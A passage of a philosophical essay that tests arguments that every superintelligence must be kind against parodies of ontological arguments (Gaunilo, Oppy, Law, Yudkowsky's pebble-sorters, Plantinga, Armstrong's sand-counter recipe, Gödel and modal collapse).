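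- Members that meet might develop norms through repeated dealings, as people do.
- Members that never meet might model one another and coordinate their choices, as in Alexander's argument.

Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this must happen. He advises people to build a superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen, respecting whatever norms there are. He also leaves the bargaining problem unsolved. The cosmic host might give one vote to each person, each civilisation or each unit of energy, and he thinks we shouldn't insist on the system that seems fairest to us.

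For this advice to be useful, quite a lot has to be true:

1. Advanced civilisations reason in similar enough ways to understand or predict one another.
2. They can coordinate across enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about places they don't control.
4. Those preferences give us a moral or practical reason to comply.
5. A superintelligence could find out what the preferences are.

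Any of these could be false. A message might take thousands of years to arrive, which would make a treaty very hard to enforce. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, or have no interest in what happens elsewhere. If one were far stronger than the rest, its rules would be closer to orders than to shared norms.

Superintelligences with the same goal might still want different outcomes. Bostrom imagines a host whose members all have the goal "I want high reward". Another AI with that goal would be of little use to them, because it would want the reward for itself. He expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms when that serves their interests. When the only reasons to comply are moral, he thinks compliance may depend on whether a superintelligence already has moral motives.

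## Can the same arguments prove rival values?

A pact among superintelligences would promote whatever its members wanted, even if that was pointless or cruel. This suggests testing any argument that advanced minds must share certain values by substituting different values and checking whether the same reasoning supports them equally well. Critics of theology have used the same test since the eleventh century.

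### Gaunilo's island

The monk Gaunilo answered Anselm's argument for God in *In Behalf of the Fool*, named for the unbeliever Anselm had set out to refute. He describes a lost island with more riches and delicacies than any other land, and imagines a man who tells him about it and then argues that it must exist. Gaunilo understands the description, the man says, so the island exists in his understanding. It would be more excellent if it existed in reality too. If it didn't, any real land would surpass it, so it wouldn't be the most excellent land. Gaunilo writes that he would think the man was joking, or else he wouldn't know which of them was the greater fool.

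The University of Notre Dame's *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* presents Gaunilo's objection as an argument with two premises. The first is that if Anselm's proof is sound, there is an equally sound proof that the greatest conceivable island exists. The second is that there is no sound proof that such an island exists. It follows that Anselm's proof isn't sound.

This doesn't show which step is wrong. A student who sees a proof that 1 equals 2 knows it contains a mistake before finding the line that divides by zero. The philosopher Graham Oppy thinks this is why the island is interesting. In a 2017 essay for *Inference*, he suggests that finding Anselm's mistake would require a theory of what it is for something to "exist in the understanding".

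The parody's premises also have to be at least as plausible as the original's. The argument that chairs are mammals and therefore have hearts doesn't discredit the same argument about dogs, because chairs aren't mammals.

Anselm replied that his reasoning works only for the being than which nothing greater can be conceived. He promised to find the lost island and give it to anyone who could make the reasoning work for something else. His reason for the exception was that anything missing from some places or times can be conceived as missing from all of them. An island is in only one place, so it can be conceived not to exist, but the greatest conceivable being would exist everywhere and always.

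Alvin Plantinga later gave a different reply. He argued that the idea of a greatest conceivable island is incoherent, like that of a largest number, because an island could always have more coconuts. Brian Garrett answered that a perfect island would have the ideal number of coconuts, as well as the ideal size and ideally white sand. In *On behalf of St Anselm*, Danielyan defends Plantinga by pointing out that Garrett's answer requires exactly one ideal size, whereas the ideal size depends on what the island is for, such as whether it has to suit ten inhabitants or ten thousand.

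Knowledge, by contrast, seems to have a maximum, since nobody could know more than every truth. So Plantinga has found a real difference between God and islands without assuming that God exists. But defenders of convergence can't use his reply, because a superintelligence needn't be the greatest possible mind.

### Beings slightly less than God

In *Godelian Ontological Arguments* (1996), Oppy constructed a parody that avoids the problem with maximums. Gödel's argument is about "positive" properties, which he left undefined but described with a few axioms. A God-like being has all the positive properties essentially. Being God-like and existing necessarily are both positive. Together with some other axioms, these claims imply that a God-like being exists in every possible world.

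Oppy removes a few properties from the list, keeps necessary existence, and defines a being that has only the remaining properties. The same steps then prove that this lesser being exists. We can keep or remove each property separately, so ten positive properties besides necessary existence would give 1,024 necessary beings, only one of which would be God.

Michael Gettings replied in 1999 that the parody contradicts itself. As Oppy reports it, his objection uses the further axiom that if a property is positive, so is having it necessarily. Alexander Pruss derives a contradiction from a similar axiom in *A Gödelian Ontological Argument Defended*. If the lesser being isn't necessarily all-knowing, and being like it is positive, then not being necessarily all-knowing is also positive, because whatever follows from a positive property is positive. But by the further axiom, being necessarily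 all-knowing is positive too, and Gödel's axioms don't allow a property and its opposite both to be positive.

Pruss himself has some doubts about the extra axiom. Creating a horse out of nothing seems positive, but being unable to refrain from creating one would be a limitation. He shows that if the axiom is false, Gödel's original argument and the parody both fail, but a modified version of Gödel's argument survives.

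In *Response to Gettings*, Oppy agreed "more or less" that his parodies had failed, and he repaired one of them. He stopped calling the lesser being's properties positive and gave them a separate name. One of these properties is having exactly the essential properties on the lesser being's list, and no God-like being could have that. So the lesser being's list is no longer part of God's, which removes the contradiction.

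There probably couldn't be both a God and one of these lesser beings, since each might have to be the sole creator of the universe. This doesn't trouble Oppy, because he claims only that an unbeliever has no more reason to accept one proof than the other.

Oppy's 2017 essay uses the same pattern to reach a conclusion that many people would find sensible. Suppose that every possible world starts from the same initial state of the universe, and that there are no gods. If we replace "positive" with "original", a word for the properties of that initial state, the argument proves that the initial state exists necessarily. An atheist will find these premises as natural as a theist finds Gödel's. So a parody can succeed by reaching a rival conclusion that its target's defenders have to reject, even if that conclusion isn't ridiculous.

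### An evil god, and the gap

In his 2010 paper on the evil-god challenge, Stephen Law compares an all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good god with a rival that has the same power and knowledge but is all-evil. He asks why believing in the good god should be much more reasonable. Most people dismiss the evil god because there is too much good in the world. By the same reasoning, there may be too much evil in it for a good god to exist.

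Theists usually answer that God has reasons to allow evil, and Law argues that similar reasons could explain why an evil god allows good. A good god might give people free will so that they can choose to be kind, accepting that some will be cruel, while an evil god might do so to make chosen cruelty possible, accepting some kindness. The ontological argument can also be reversed to conclude that the worst conceivable being must exist, because a real monster is more evil than an imaginary one.

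Collins adds more reversals:

- Some theists think God lets people suffer to test their faith. Collins thinks this suits an evil god better. Good things in the world make it irrational to believe in an evil god, and an evil god might enjoy irrational worship.
- Some suffering may be a punishment that people deserve. An evil god could let wicked people enjoy rewards that they don't deserve.
- Augustine held that evil is only an absence of good, as disease is an absence of health. Someone could say instead that good is only an absence of evil, and Schopenhauer did think that happiness was merely the end of a desire or a pain.
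- A good god may be unable to create the best possible world because there is always a better one. There may be no worst possible world either, so an evil god needn't have created it.

According to Page and Baker-Hytch, in *Meeting the evil god challenge*, this parody requires three kinds of symmetry. An evil god has to be as coherent an idea as a good one, the evidence for a god has to support both equally, and the excuses for each have to be equally good. A theist who breaks any of these symmetries has met the challenge. (Weaver's argument that an evil god is impossible was an attempt to break the first.)

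Page and Baker-Hytch try to break the first with a version of Augustine's view. They think a thing is good if it does what things of its kind are supposed to do, and bad if it fails to. Badness is then always a failure to be something else, so nothing could be wholly evil. They complain that Collins reversed only the weaker arguments for Augustine's view when he needed to match the strongest.

That is a fair complaint, but it may give the theist only a small advantage. If there is a 40% chance that this view of evil is right, and the two gods are otherwise equally probable, a good god is only about 1.7 times as probable as an evil one. The view also doesn't help with superintelligence. Page and Baker-Hytch include good assassins among their examples of good things, and by the same standard a good paperclip-maker makes a lot of paperclips.

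Hendricks and Mooney argue in *The Gap in the Evil God Challenge* that Law's challenge is a special case of an older difficulty, the gap problem. Many arguments for God lead only to a necessary being, a first cause or a designer. The theist still has to show that this being is all-powerful, all-knowing and good. Hume pointed out that a designer of the world might not be much like God, and a necessary being might just be the first state of the physical universe.

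A solution to the gap problem would also answer Law. Hendricks and Mooney illustrate this with Swinburne's argument that the simplest all-knowing and all-powerful being has no brute preferences, and so always does what is best. Collins reports that Law had already replied to appeals to simplicity. Law argued that it is simpler to suppose that a thousand elves live in Swindon than that they live there with fairies on their heads, but that this isn't much of a reason to believe in the elves.

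An answer to Law might not solve the gap problem, however, because a theist who had ruled out an evil god would still have to rule out a limited one. Arguments about superintelligence can leave a similar gap. A proof that no superintelligence would be malicious would not rule out the sand-counter, which has no malice but doesn't care about us.

### The pebble-sorters

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, parodies the hope that a superintelligence would find the right values by itself. It describes a species whose greatest passion is sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Their philosophers hold that the only good reason to eat is to be able to sort pebbles. The creatures build heaps of 23 or 29 pebbles, but they can't say what makes a heap correct.

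A leader called Biko once made a heap of 91 pebbles, and his followers copied it for centuries, until educated people came to feel that it was wrong. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The reader can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers, divisible only by themselves and 1, but the pebble-sorters haven't. Neither 91 nor 1,957 is prime, because 91 is 7 times 13 and 1,957 is 19 times 103.

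The pebble-sorters are about to build an AI. A few sceptics, the Heap Relativists, warn that it might decide to make heaps of 8. Nearly everyone else finds this absurd, because an AI with a brain the size of a planet couldn't be so stupid. If Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, they think, it would have become intelligent enough to see the mistake and would have rewritten its own goal.

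The pebble-sorters even have evidence. Richer and better educated civilisations agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed. Their closest animal relatives make heaps of only 2 or 3, and occasionally an incorrect 9, while fish make no heaps at all. So the pebble-sorters hurry on with their AI and don't worry about what it will want.

Their reasoning matches the argument from moral knowledge line by line:

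| | Moral knowledge | Heap knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. | Some claims about which heaps are correct are true whatever anyone thinks of them. |
| 2 | It is possible to know which ones they are. | It is possible to know which ones they are. |
| 3 | A superintelligence would know them. | A superintelligence would know them. |
| 4 | Whoever sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it. | Whoever sincerely judges a heap correct has some motivation to build it. |
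| 5 | So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right. | So a superintelligence would have some motivation to build correct heaps. |

If "correct" just means "prime", the first three lines are at least as plausible for heaps as for morality. 91 isn't prime, whatever anyone thinks, and a superintelligence could find that out. People disagree much more about whether there are moral truths and whether anyone can know them.

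The two arguments differ in the fourth line. Most people know that 13 is prime and have never wanted to make a heap of 13 pebbles. To a pebble-sorter, a human mathematician would be like the professor of ethics who doesn't care about morality. The pebble-sorters might insist, as some internalists do about the professor, that the mathematician doesn't *sincerely* judge any heap to be correct. But then a superintelligence might not make sincere judgements about heaps either, however many primes it knew.

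Premise 4 seems to us much less plausible for heaps than for morality, so the parody isn't perfect. But the pebble-sorters would find their version obvious, since everyone they have ever met who judged a heap correct also wanted to build it. Our evidence that moral judgements motivate people has the same weakness, because it comes mostly from creatures who already care about morality. The parable therefore gives us a reason to distrust premise 4, by showing how a whole species could find such a premise obvious and be wrong.

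In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story, about aliens who care how many stones are in their nests. In a passage that appears in *IABIED misc discussion thread*, they say most other species probably wouldn't choose to have a large prime number of stones in every home, because there are so many other ways to be. They think this is as easy to predict as a lottery ticket losing, and they expect something similar of powerful AIs. But all lottery tickets have the same chance of winning, while people who build an AI try to influence which goals it gets.

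### Is morality different from heap-sorting?

A moral realist can object that the comparison is unfair, because it is a fact that nobody ought to torture children for fun, but it isn't a fact that anyone *ought* to make heaps of 13, even though 13 is prime. If the pebble-sorters use "correct" to mean "prime", the truths they have discovered give nobody a reason to do anything. If they mean that people ought to build the heap, the first line of their argument is false.

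A pebble-sorter could say the same about humans. Humans know a lot about which acts cause suffering, but as far as the pebble-sorter can see, those facts give nobody a reason to do anything unless the acts affect the heaps. If each side can appeal only to its own confidence, neither has an advantage. Oppy finds a similar problem in Gödel's argument. He thinks an atheist could reasonably say that being God-like is positive only if something *is* God-like, in which case a person must already believe in God to accept the axioms.

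But the realist may have a better way to distinguish morality from heap-sorting. Pain matters to the creature that feels it, whether or not it has any moral beliefs, while nothing matters to a pebble. Even a pebble-sorter with a toothache would presumably want the pain to stop for its own sake. This difference doesn't depend on what a superintelligence would want, so the realist can appeal to it without assuming the conclusion.

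It supports moral realism, which is premise 1, but gives little support to premise 4. A creature in pain wants the pain to stop because the pain is its own. A superintelligence could know exactly how much the creature was suffering, and that it ought to help, and be as unmoved as we are by truths about prime numbers. The realist might add that moral truths, unlike truths about primes, motivate every mind that understands them. But this is almost exactly what the argument was supposed to prove about superintelligence, so the realist would need an independent reason to believe it.

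### A pact of heap-builders

The argument from bargaining is easier to parody, because none of Alexander's steps depends on what the superintelligences want. Suppose that out of every 1,000 superintelligences in the multiverse, 900 want heaps of pebbles and 100 want happy people. Each gains one unit of utility for every tonne of matter used for its goal. A tonne made into heaps adds 900 units to the total, while a tonne used to make people happy adds 100. Under a pact that maximised total utility, the superintelligences would turn all the matter they could into heaps, and by Alexander's last step this would be the moral law.

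The 100 would have no reason to join on those terms. They might insist on a share proportional to their numbers, but even then nine-tenths of all matter would go into heaps.

Most superintelligences probably won't want heaps, but a defender of the pact still has to say what most of them *will* want and why it would resemble human morality. Perhaps species that evolve in groups usually learn to cooperate, and then build machines that care about cooperation. If so, the members already share values when they join the pact, and bargaining only combines them. How often this happens is a question for biology and engineering.

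A utilitarian who thinks morality is about satisfying preferences could also accept the conclusion. If nearly everyone with any power prefers heaps, perhaps we ought to build heaps. This is consistent, but few people who hope a superintelligence will be moral are hoping for that. Utilitarians who think only happiness matters can't use this reasoning, because a machine might want heaps without getting any pleasure from them. The gap problem applies to the pact as it does to a first cause, since the pact could be real and extremely powerful without being good.

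Gewirth's argument is harder to parody because he names the values he defends, freedom and well-being. Every agent needs some of each to act, while hardly any agent needs a heap of 13 pebbles. A parody does little to weaken the argument from shared means, because that argument doesn't claim that agents share any final values. A heap-builder that gathers resources fits its prediction.

### When does a parody fail?

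A parody fails if the original argument has a premise more plausible than its counterpart in the parody, and if a defender of the original can explain the difference without relying on the conclusion. Plantinga's reply to Gaunilo meets this standard, because there would be no greatest possible island whether or not God existed. A theist who rejected Oppy's lesser beings because God exists would not meet it. Even when a parody fails, the original may be a bad argument for some other reason, as Anselm's is if Kant was right. To answer the pebble-sorters, an internalist has to explain why learning that cruelty is wrong would motivate a mind that had never cared about anyone, when learning that 13 is prime wouldn't motivate it to sort pebbles.

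## Who has to show that convergence is possible?

A defender of convergence who can't yet give that explanation might fall back on a claim that sounds more modest: even if nobody has proved that every superintelligence must be kind, surely it's possible that this is a necessary truth. Even a critic might grant this. But in the most discussed modern version of the ontological argument, a similar concession is nearly all the theologian needs to conclude that God exists.

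### From possible to actual

Alvin Plantinga published this version in *The Nature of Necessity* (1974). His "maximally great" being exists in every possible world, with the same perfect power, knowledge and goodness in each. In outline, the argument is:

1. It is possible that there is a maximally great being.
2. If there were such a being, its existence would be a necessary truth.
3. So it is possible that its existence is a necessary truth.
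4. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
5. So there is a maximally great being in every possible world, including ours.

Line 1 is the possibility premise. Line 2 follows from the definition, because a being that was missing from some worlds wouldn't be maximally great. Line 4 is a rule of S5, a system of modal logic, which is the logic of possibility and necessity. If ◊ stands for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily", the rule is:

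◊□p → □p

To see why someone might accept it, think of possible worlds as cities, and of the worlds possible from a given world as the cities with a direct flight from there. In S5, there are direct flights between all the cities. So if it is raining in every city with a direct flight from Lima, it is raining here too, because there is a flight from Lima to here. If some flights went only one way, it could be raining in every city with a direct flight from Lima and still be dry here.

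Stacey (2023), in *Modal Ontological Arguments*, reports that most philosophers accept S5 as the right logic for this kind of possibility. The argument would still show that God actually exists under a weaker logic in which, whenever one world is possible relative to another, the reverse also holds. So most critics focus on the premise that God's existence is possible.

Plantinga thought it was rational to accept the possibility premise, and therefore rational to accept the conclusion that God exists, but he didn't think he had proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this won't persuade people who think belief in God is irrational, because they will think accepting the premise is just as irrational.

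### The argument in reverse

An atheist can use the same definition to argue for the opposite conclusion:

1. It is possible that there is no maximally great being.
2. If there were such a being, its existence would be a necessary truth.
3. So there is no such being.

This works because a being that exists in every possible world can't be missing from any of them. The two possibility premises can't both be true, and some critics find them equally plausible, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Modal Ontological Arguments for the Existence of God* (2021) explains. Joseph Schmid calls this the symmetry problem in his survey *Modal Ontological Arguments*. Without a reason to prefer one premise, neither argument should change anyone's mind.

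Stacey remarks that the possibility premise seems much less intuitive once a person accepts the rest of Plantinga's argument. Given the other steps, saying "God might exist" amounts to saying that God does exist, so it is a larger concession than it sounds.

### Attempts to break the tie

Schmid's survey covers about a dozen attempts to break the tie. Nearly all of them rely on a sign of possibility that God's existence has and God's non-existence lacks. Leibniz, for example, thought we may presume that any being is possible until someone proves otherwise. But then we may also presume that there could be a being who *knows* that there is no God. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if such a being is possible, so is God's non-existence.

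Carl Kordig argued that a perfect being ought to exist, and that whatever ought to exist is possible. Schmid answers that some people also think there ought to be no possible world that contains terrible suffering. If the modal logic S5 is right, the range of possible worlds could not have been different, so the claim that it ought to be a certain way doesn't show that it can be. Likewise, it would be very good if intelligence guaranteed kindness, but that doesn't show that such convergence is possible.

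James Henry Collin's attempt relies on the idea that a person couldn't have come from a different sperm and egg. We can tell a coherent story in which Napoleon came from a different pair, but on this view the story describes something impossible. So a coherent story isn't always enough to show that something is possible, and sometimes we first need evidence that it is actually true. Collin argues that the atheist's premise needs such evidence. It implies that physical things could exist without a perfect being, and we can't confirm this by observing them. He thinks the theist's premise has no similar problem.

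Schmid, in *Symmetry's revenge*, replies that the theist's premise also has two implications about physical things that we can't check by observation. A perfect being would presumably have to be the source of everything else, so the premise implies that physical things couldn't exist without one. It also implies that physical things don't depend on an imperfect being that is the only necessary being, and no observation of their mass or position could rule out that dependence.

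Other philosophers have tried to break the tie between Plantinga's argument and its reversal in the atheist's favour by using a weaker logic, in which one world can be possible relative to another without the reverse being true. As Rutten reports in *Symmetry Regained or Asymmetry Reversed?* (2025), Fritz, Lo and Schmid showed that the reversed argument still works in this logic, while Plantinga's doesn't. Rutten replies that a theist can add a parallel premise, that if God does not exist, then God's existence is impossible. Together with the claim that God is possible, this premise implies that God exists, even in the weaker logic.

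A reader had already suggested much the same thing to Pruss (2018), who answered that "if there is a God, there must be one" follows from the concept of God, while "if there is no God, there can't be one" follows only with a stronger logic. Rutten thinks that anyone who expects God's nature to be stable across possible worlds has some reason to accept both premises, which again leaves neither side with an advantage.

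### Two senses of "might"

Before anyone had found the factors of 1,957, a pebble-sorter in Yudkowsky's parable could correctly say that it might be prime, in the sense that nothing the pebble-sorters knew ruled it out. But 1,957 is 19 times 103 in every possible world, so it could never have been prime.

*A simple ontological argument for Atheism* (2015) applies this distinction to God. When people say that God might exist, they usually mean that, for all they know, there is a God. Plantinga's premise is the very different claim that there is a God in at least one possible world.

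People can make the same mistake about convergence:

1. For all we know, every superintelligence must be kind.
2. So it is possible that every superintelligence must be kind.
3. So, by the rule of S5, every superintelligence must be kind.

Line 1 is reasonable, and line 3 follows from line 2, but line 2 doesn't follow from line 1. A pessimist could use the same step to go from "for all we know, a cruel superintelligence is possible" to the conclusion that one *is* possible. Both arguments start from a reasonable admission of ignorance, but their conclusions contradict each other, so this can't be a good way to reason.

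Peter van Inwagen has proposed a general principle about such cases. Suppose we know that a claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but have no idea which. Then we also have no idea whether it is possibly true. Stacey gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has seen neither a proof nor a counterexample can't begin by granting that it is at least possible, because if it is possible, it is true. (Stacey accepts this example but doubts that it establishes the general principle.)

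The principle fits convergence well. If S5 is right, "every superintelligence must be kind" and "it is possible that every superintelligence must be kind" are equivalent, so someone who is 20% confident of the first should be 20% confident of the second. If the second seems almost certain to them, that is because they are reading "possible" as "possible for all we know".

We can't settle the question by giving each side an even chance either. Pruss mentions Plantinga's remark that, given the two arguments about God, it may seem reasonable to give the possibility premise a probability of a half. Suppose one person thinks every superintelligence must care most about kindness, another thinks it must be pebbles, and a third thinks it must be sand. If superintelligences are possible at all, no more than one of these people is right, but if we gave each of them an even chance, the probabilities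 would add up to 150%.

A critic of convergence also needs an argument that a superintelligence that isn't kind is possible. This claim is the denial of "every superintelligence must be kind", so asserting it without an argument is just asserting that convergence is false. Pruss noticed a similar problem with the reversed argument about God. He at first thought it was slightly better because it needs less modal logic, but then it occurred to him that its conclusion follows so directly from its possibility premise that it is more open to the charge of assuming what it sets out to prove.

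So a defender of convergence has to give reasons to think that it is possibly necessary, just as a critic has to give reasons to think that the sand-counter is possible.

### Can anyone imagine the sand-counter?

Bostrom warns readers not to expect human motives in a machine, writing that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count grains of sand. The example supports that warning well. But the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is logically possible, and being able to imagine something is weak evidence that it is possible.

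We can imagine a newspaper headline announcing that a mathematician has found the largest prime number, but we are imagining only the headline, since there is no largest prime. Similarly, someone who pictures a machine counting sand on a beach may just be attaching the word "superintelligent" to it, without imagining how such a mind would think. A defender of convergence could say that if we imagined its thoughts in enough detail, we would see that it had to care about more than sand. Schmid notes that some philosophers distrust conceivability in cases far from ordinary experience, and a mind far above the human level is such a case.

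Still, imagination helps the critic of convergence a little more than the defender. The critic has to picture only one superintelligence that isn't kind, while the defender has to picture a world where superintelligences *couldn't* have been unkind, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Stacey makes the same point about God, arguing that it isn't enough to show that a being with divine qualities exists in some possible world, because it would also have to exist necessarily there.

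Another argument that the sand-counter is possible starts from a very limited robot, which could count sand. A superintelligent sand-counter seems to differ from it only in degree. Joshua Rasmussen has defended a principle that properties which differ only in degree tend to be either all possible or all impossible, and used it to argue that maximal greatness is possible. But there are exceptions. Regular solids can have 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 faces, but not 100. A defender of convergence can say that there is also a limit to how intelligent a mind can be without caring about others, but they would have to explain why.

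### Armstrong's recipe

Armstrong has a stronger argument for the sand-counter, because he tries to explain how to build one. He begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that is about as good as any agent could be at getting reward. The description works for any reward signal, so we could reward the agent for counting sand as easily as for anything else. No computer could run AIXI itself, and the computable versions would need enormous amounts of computing power.

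To get from these super-agents to an AI that could exist in our world, Armstrong imagines asking one of them to design a smaller AI with the same goal. If it succeeds, the smaller AI is possible, even if nobody could ever build the super-agent. But the argument works only if the super-agent can succeed, and it couldn't if an efficient sand-counter were impossible.

Armstrong's argument from oracles is more convincing. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose we attach one to a human-level AI whose goal is to count sand. The human-level AI asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to, and chooses the one that gets the most sand counted. The combined system is then a superintelligence with that goal. Armstrong argues that every superintelligence has to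 be able to predict the results of its actions, so anyone who thinks the combined system is impossible has to believe that only agents with certain goals can have this ability.

Armstrong also lists what someone has to accept if they think there is a goal, G, that no efficient agent could have. Besides the failures of evolution and of a society with a million years to work on the problem, the list includes these:

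- No amount of training by reward could produce an efficient agent with goal G.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G couldn't do it.
- No alien society could do it either.

Armstrong thinks the claim about human society goes against everything we know about people. If a powerful being credibly threatened to destroy a country unless it counted the sand on Boracay, the country would soon set up an efficient ministry to count it. Counting would be only an instrumental goal, a means to survival. Armstrong therefore suggests building the threat into the machine, with a simple part that measures how much sand has been counted and punishes the rest of the system if the count is too low. The whole machine would then behave as if sand-counting were its final goal, though a critic might deny that it was.

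The claim that nearly all superintelligences we might design would end up with the same few goals is even harder to believe. For it to be true, designers with immoral aims who tried to make an AI that didn't care about morality would have to fail every time, even if they knew about the danger and did everything they could to avoid it. Armstrong also asks why their failures should all produce the same goals, when archers who miss a target usually scatter their arrows all over the field.

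### Does a recipe settle it?

A method for doing something can be better evidence that it is possible than the ability to imagine it. For example, people could imagine someone constructing a regular 17-sided polygon using only a ruler and compass, and they could just as easily imagine someone squaring the circle with the same tools. Gauss showed how to do the first, but the second is impossible, and nobody could have learned this just by imagining them.

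A recipe also meets Schmid's conditions for breaking a tie. If we know how to make something, it is possible, and those who claim that *all* superintelligences must be kind can offer no matching recipe. Instructions for building a kind superintelligence would show only that a kind one is possible, which Bostrom and Armstrong already believe.

But Armstrong's recipe is less complete than Gauss's, because nobody has made all the ingredients. A defender of convergence could object, for instance, that if every superintelligence cares about doing right, the oracle might refuse to help with a harmful plan or give misleading answers. Armstrong would then have assumed that a superintelligence could lack moral values, which is what he needed to show.

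The best reply is that an oracle doesn't have to want anything. A weather model forecasts storms equally well for a lifeboat crew and for smugglers. We can even start with the kind superintelligence the defender already believes in. Suppose it predicts the results of each plan, scores each result for kindness, and carries out the plan with the highest score. If we replace the kindness score with the number of grains counted, the predictions are as good as before, so the new machine should be just as capable.

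Armstrong points out that humans and neural networks don't have a separate part for scoring results, and he says that his arguments don't prove the orthogonality thesis for the AI systems people could actually build. But one possible design for an unkind superintelligence, even an impractical one, is enough to refute the claim that *every* superintelligence must be kind.

In an earlier draft, Armstrong wrote that his paper would succeed if it made people argue for convergence instead of treating it as the default, which is fair. But he added that, at least in theory, we can assume the orthogonality thesis until someone identifies an impossible goal and gives strong reasons why it is impossible. Without the recipe, this would repeat Leibniz's presumption, which is no better an argument for the possibility of sand-counters than for the possibility of God. Because he has the recipe, he can reasonably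 ask his opponents which step goes wrong.

Defenders of convergence could answer by proving that a sand-counting superintelligence is impossible. To do that, they would have to explain why replacing the kindness score would damage the machine's predictions or planning. Such a proof would outweigh even a very plausible recipe for building the machine, as it did for squaring the circle. They might instead object that a machine made of predictions and scores doesn't really understand anything, but it could still predict and plan far better than humans do.

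Those who argue that every superintelligence must be kind could also make the weaker claim that superintelligences will tend to be kind, but then they need evidence about which minds people are likely to build.

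## If reason fixes values, does it fix everything?

Even if someone proved by reasoning alone that every superintelligence must share certain values, we should still check what else the premises imply, because an argument can prove too much. The premises of Kurt Gödel's ontological argument imply that there is a God, but they also imply that nothing could have been different.

### Gödel's axioms

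Gödel worked on his argument for decades. In the spring of 1970, he asked the logician Dana Scott to look after some papers in case he died, including a short sketch of the proof. Scott soon mentioned it in a seminar, although Gödel had shown it to him in confidence. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) write in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that Scott still finds this embarrassing. Scott had also changed the proof slightly, and most later discussions use his version.

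Gödel suggested that the "positive" properties in his proof could be positive in a moral and aesthetic sense. A God-like being is one that has them all. In plain English, Scott's version has five axioms:

1. Of any property and its opposite, exactly one is positive.
2. Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. A property that is positive in one possible world is positive in all of them.
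5. Necessary existence is positive.

Gödel gives "necessary existence" an unusual meaning, based on his idea of an essence. A thing's essence is a property it has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A teacup's essence would include its exact weight and the chip in its rim. A thing exists necessarily, in this sense, if something with its essence exists in every possible world.

Plantinga has to assume that a perfect being is possible, but Gödel tries to prove it. If being God-like were impossible, it would imply every property, including its own opposite, just as being a round square implies both being round and not being round. By axiom 2 the opposite would be positive too, and axiom 1 rules this out. So a God-like being is possible.

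Gödel then shows that if such a being is possible, it exists. A God-like being can't have a property that isn't positive, because it would also have the opposite of that property. So all its properties are positive, and they are positive in every possible world, which means anything God-like in any world has the same properties. This makes being God-like its essence. By axiom 5 it exists necessarily, so if there is a God-like being in one possible world, there is one in every possible world.

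### Sobel's derivation

In 1987, the philosopher Howard Sobel showed that the same axioms lead to modal collapse, in which every truth is a necessary truth. Koons (2005) explains how in *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof*. We can start from any truth, however trivial, such as that a sparrow landed on a certain roof this morning.

1. By Gödel's argument, there is a God-like being.
2. Since the sparrow landed, this being has the property of existing while it is true that the sparrow landed.
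3. Being God-like is its essence, and an essence implies all of a thing's properties. So anything God-like, in any possible world, exists while it is true that the sparrow landed.
4. There is something God-like in every possible world.
5. So it is true in every possible world that the sparrow landed.

The same steps work for any truth *p*. In symbols, the result is:

p → □p

If every truth is necessary, a result called modal collapse, then John, whose only pets are two dogs, could never have kept a canary. A murderer could not have refrained from killing, and God could not have made a world without the murder. Theologians have usually taught that God created the world freely and might have created a different one or none, but modal collapse leaves God no alternatives. Koons calls this result a disaster because he finds it clear that many things could have been otherwise.

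Gödel may not have minded the modal collapse. Kovač (2012), in *Modal Collapse in Gödel's Ontological Proof*, points to a note in which Gödel considers assuming the collapse and deriving God's existence from it. Gödel calls this "the bad way" and thinks the collapse should instead follow from God's existence. Kovač connects this with Gödel's work on relativity, which had convinced Gödel that time doesn't objectively pass.

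Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, quote Gödel's reply to the worry about free will. He thought a person could know in advance exactly what they would do and still be free, because "One does not deliberately do the opposite of what one wants." This is a fair point about prediction, since you can order the soup freely even if your friends know you will because you love soup. But modal collapse also implies that your tastes couldn't have been different.

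### How to avoid the collapse

Sobel's derivation relies on strange properties, such as a teacup's property of existing while it is true that a sparrow landed in another country. The landing makes no difference to the teacup. Koons suggests limiting Gödel's axioms to intrinsic properties, those that depend only on what a thing is like in itself. Step 2 then fails, but Gödel's own argument still works. This allows sparrows to have behaved differently even though God's nature could not have been different. Many traditional theologians already believe something like this, though they have to explain how such a God can know and care about events that could have gone differently.

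(Koons rejects Gödel's argument for another reason. He shows that necessary existence, in Gödel's sense, is positive only if every positive property belongs to something in every possible world. Being God-like is one of those properties, so nobody has reason to accept axiom 5 unless they already think that God exists necessarily.)

The philosopher C. Anthony Anderson proposed the best-known repair in 1990. He keeps the half of axiom 1 that says a property and its opposite can't both be positive, but drops the half that says one of them must be. Some properties can then be neutral. Gödel's conclusion no longer follows, so Anderson also changes two definitions. A being is now God-like if its *necessary* properties are exactly the positive ones, and a thing's essence implies its necessary properties and no others.

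Anderson's God can therefore have a neutral property in one possible world and lack it in another. God has the property of existing while it is true that the sparrow landed, but doesn't have it necessarily, so God's essence doesn't imply that the sparrow landed, and Sobel's third step fails. Oppy writes in *Inference* that most people who have considered Gödel's stronger axiom think it was a mistake, and that nothing of value seems to be lost without it.

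Melvin Fitting's 2002 repair applies "positive" to groups of things. In a world where the sparrow landed, everything has the property of existing while it is true that the sparrow landed, so the group of things with that property is the group of everything. God belongs to the group of everything in all possible worlds, but that doesn't imply that the sparrow landed in all of them.

### What the computers found

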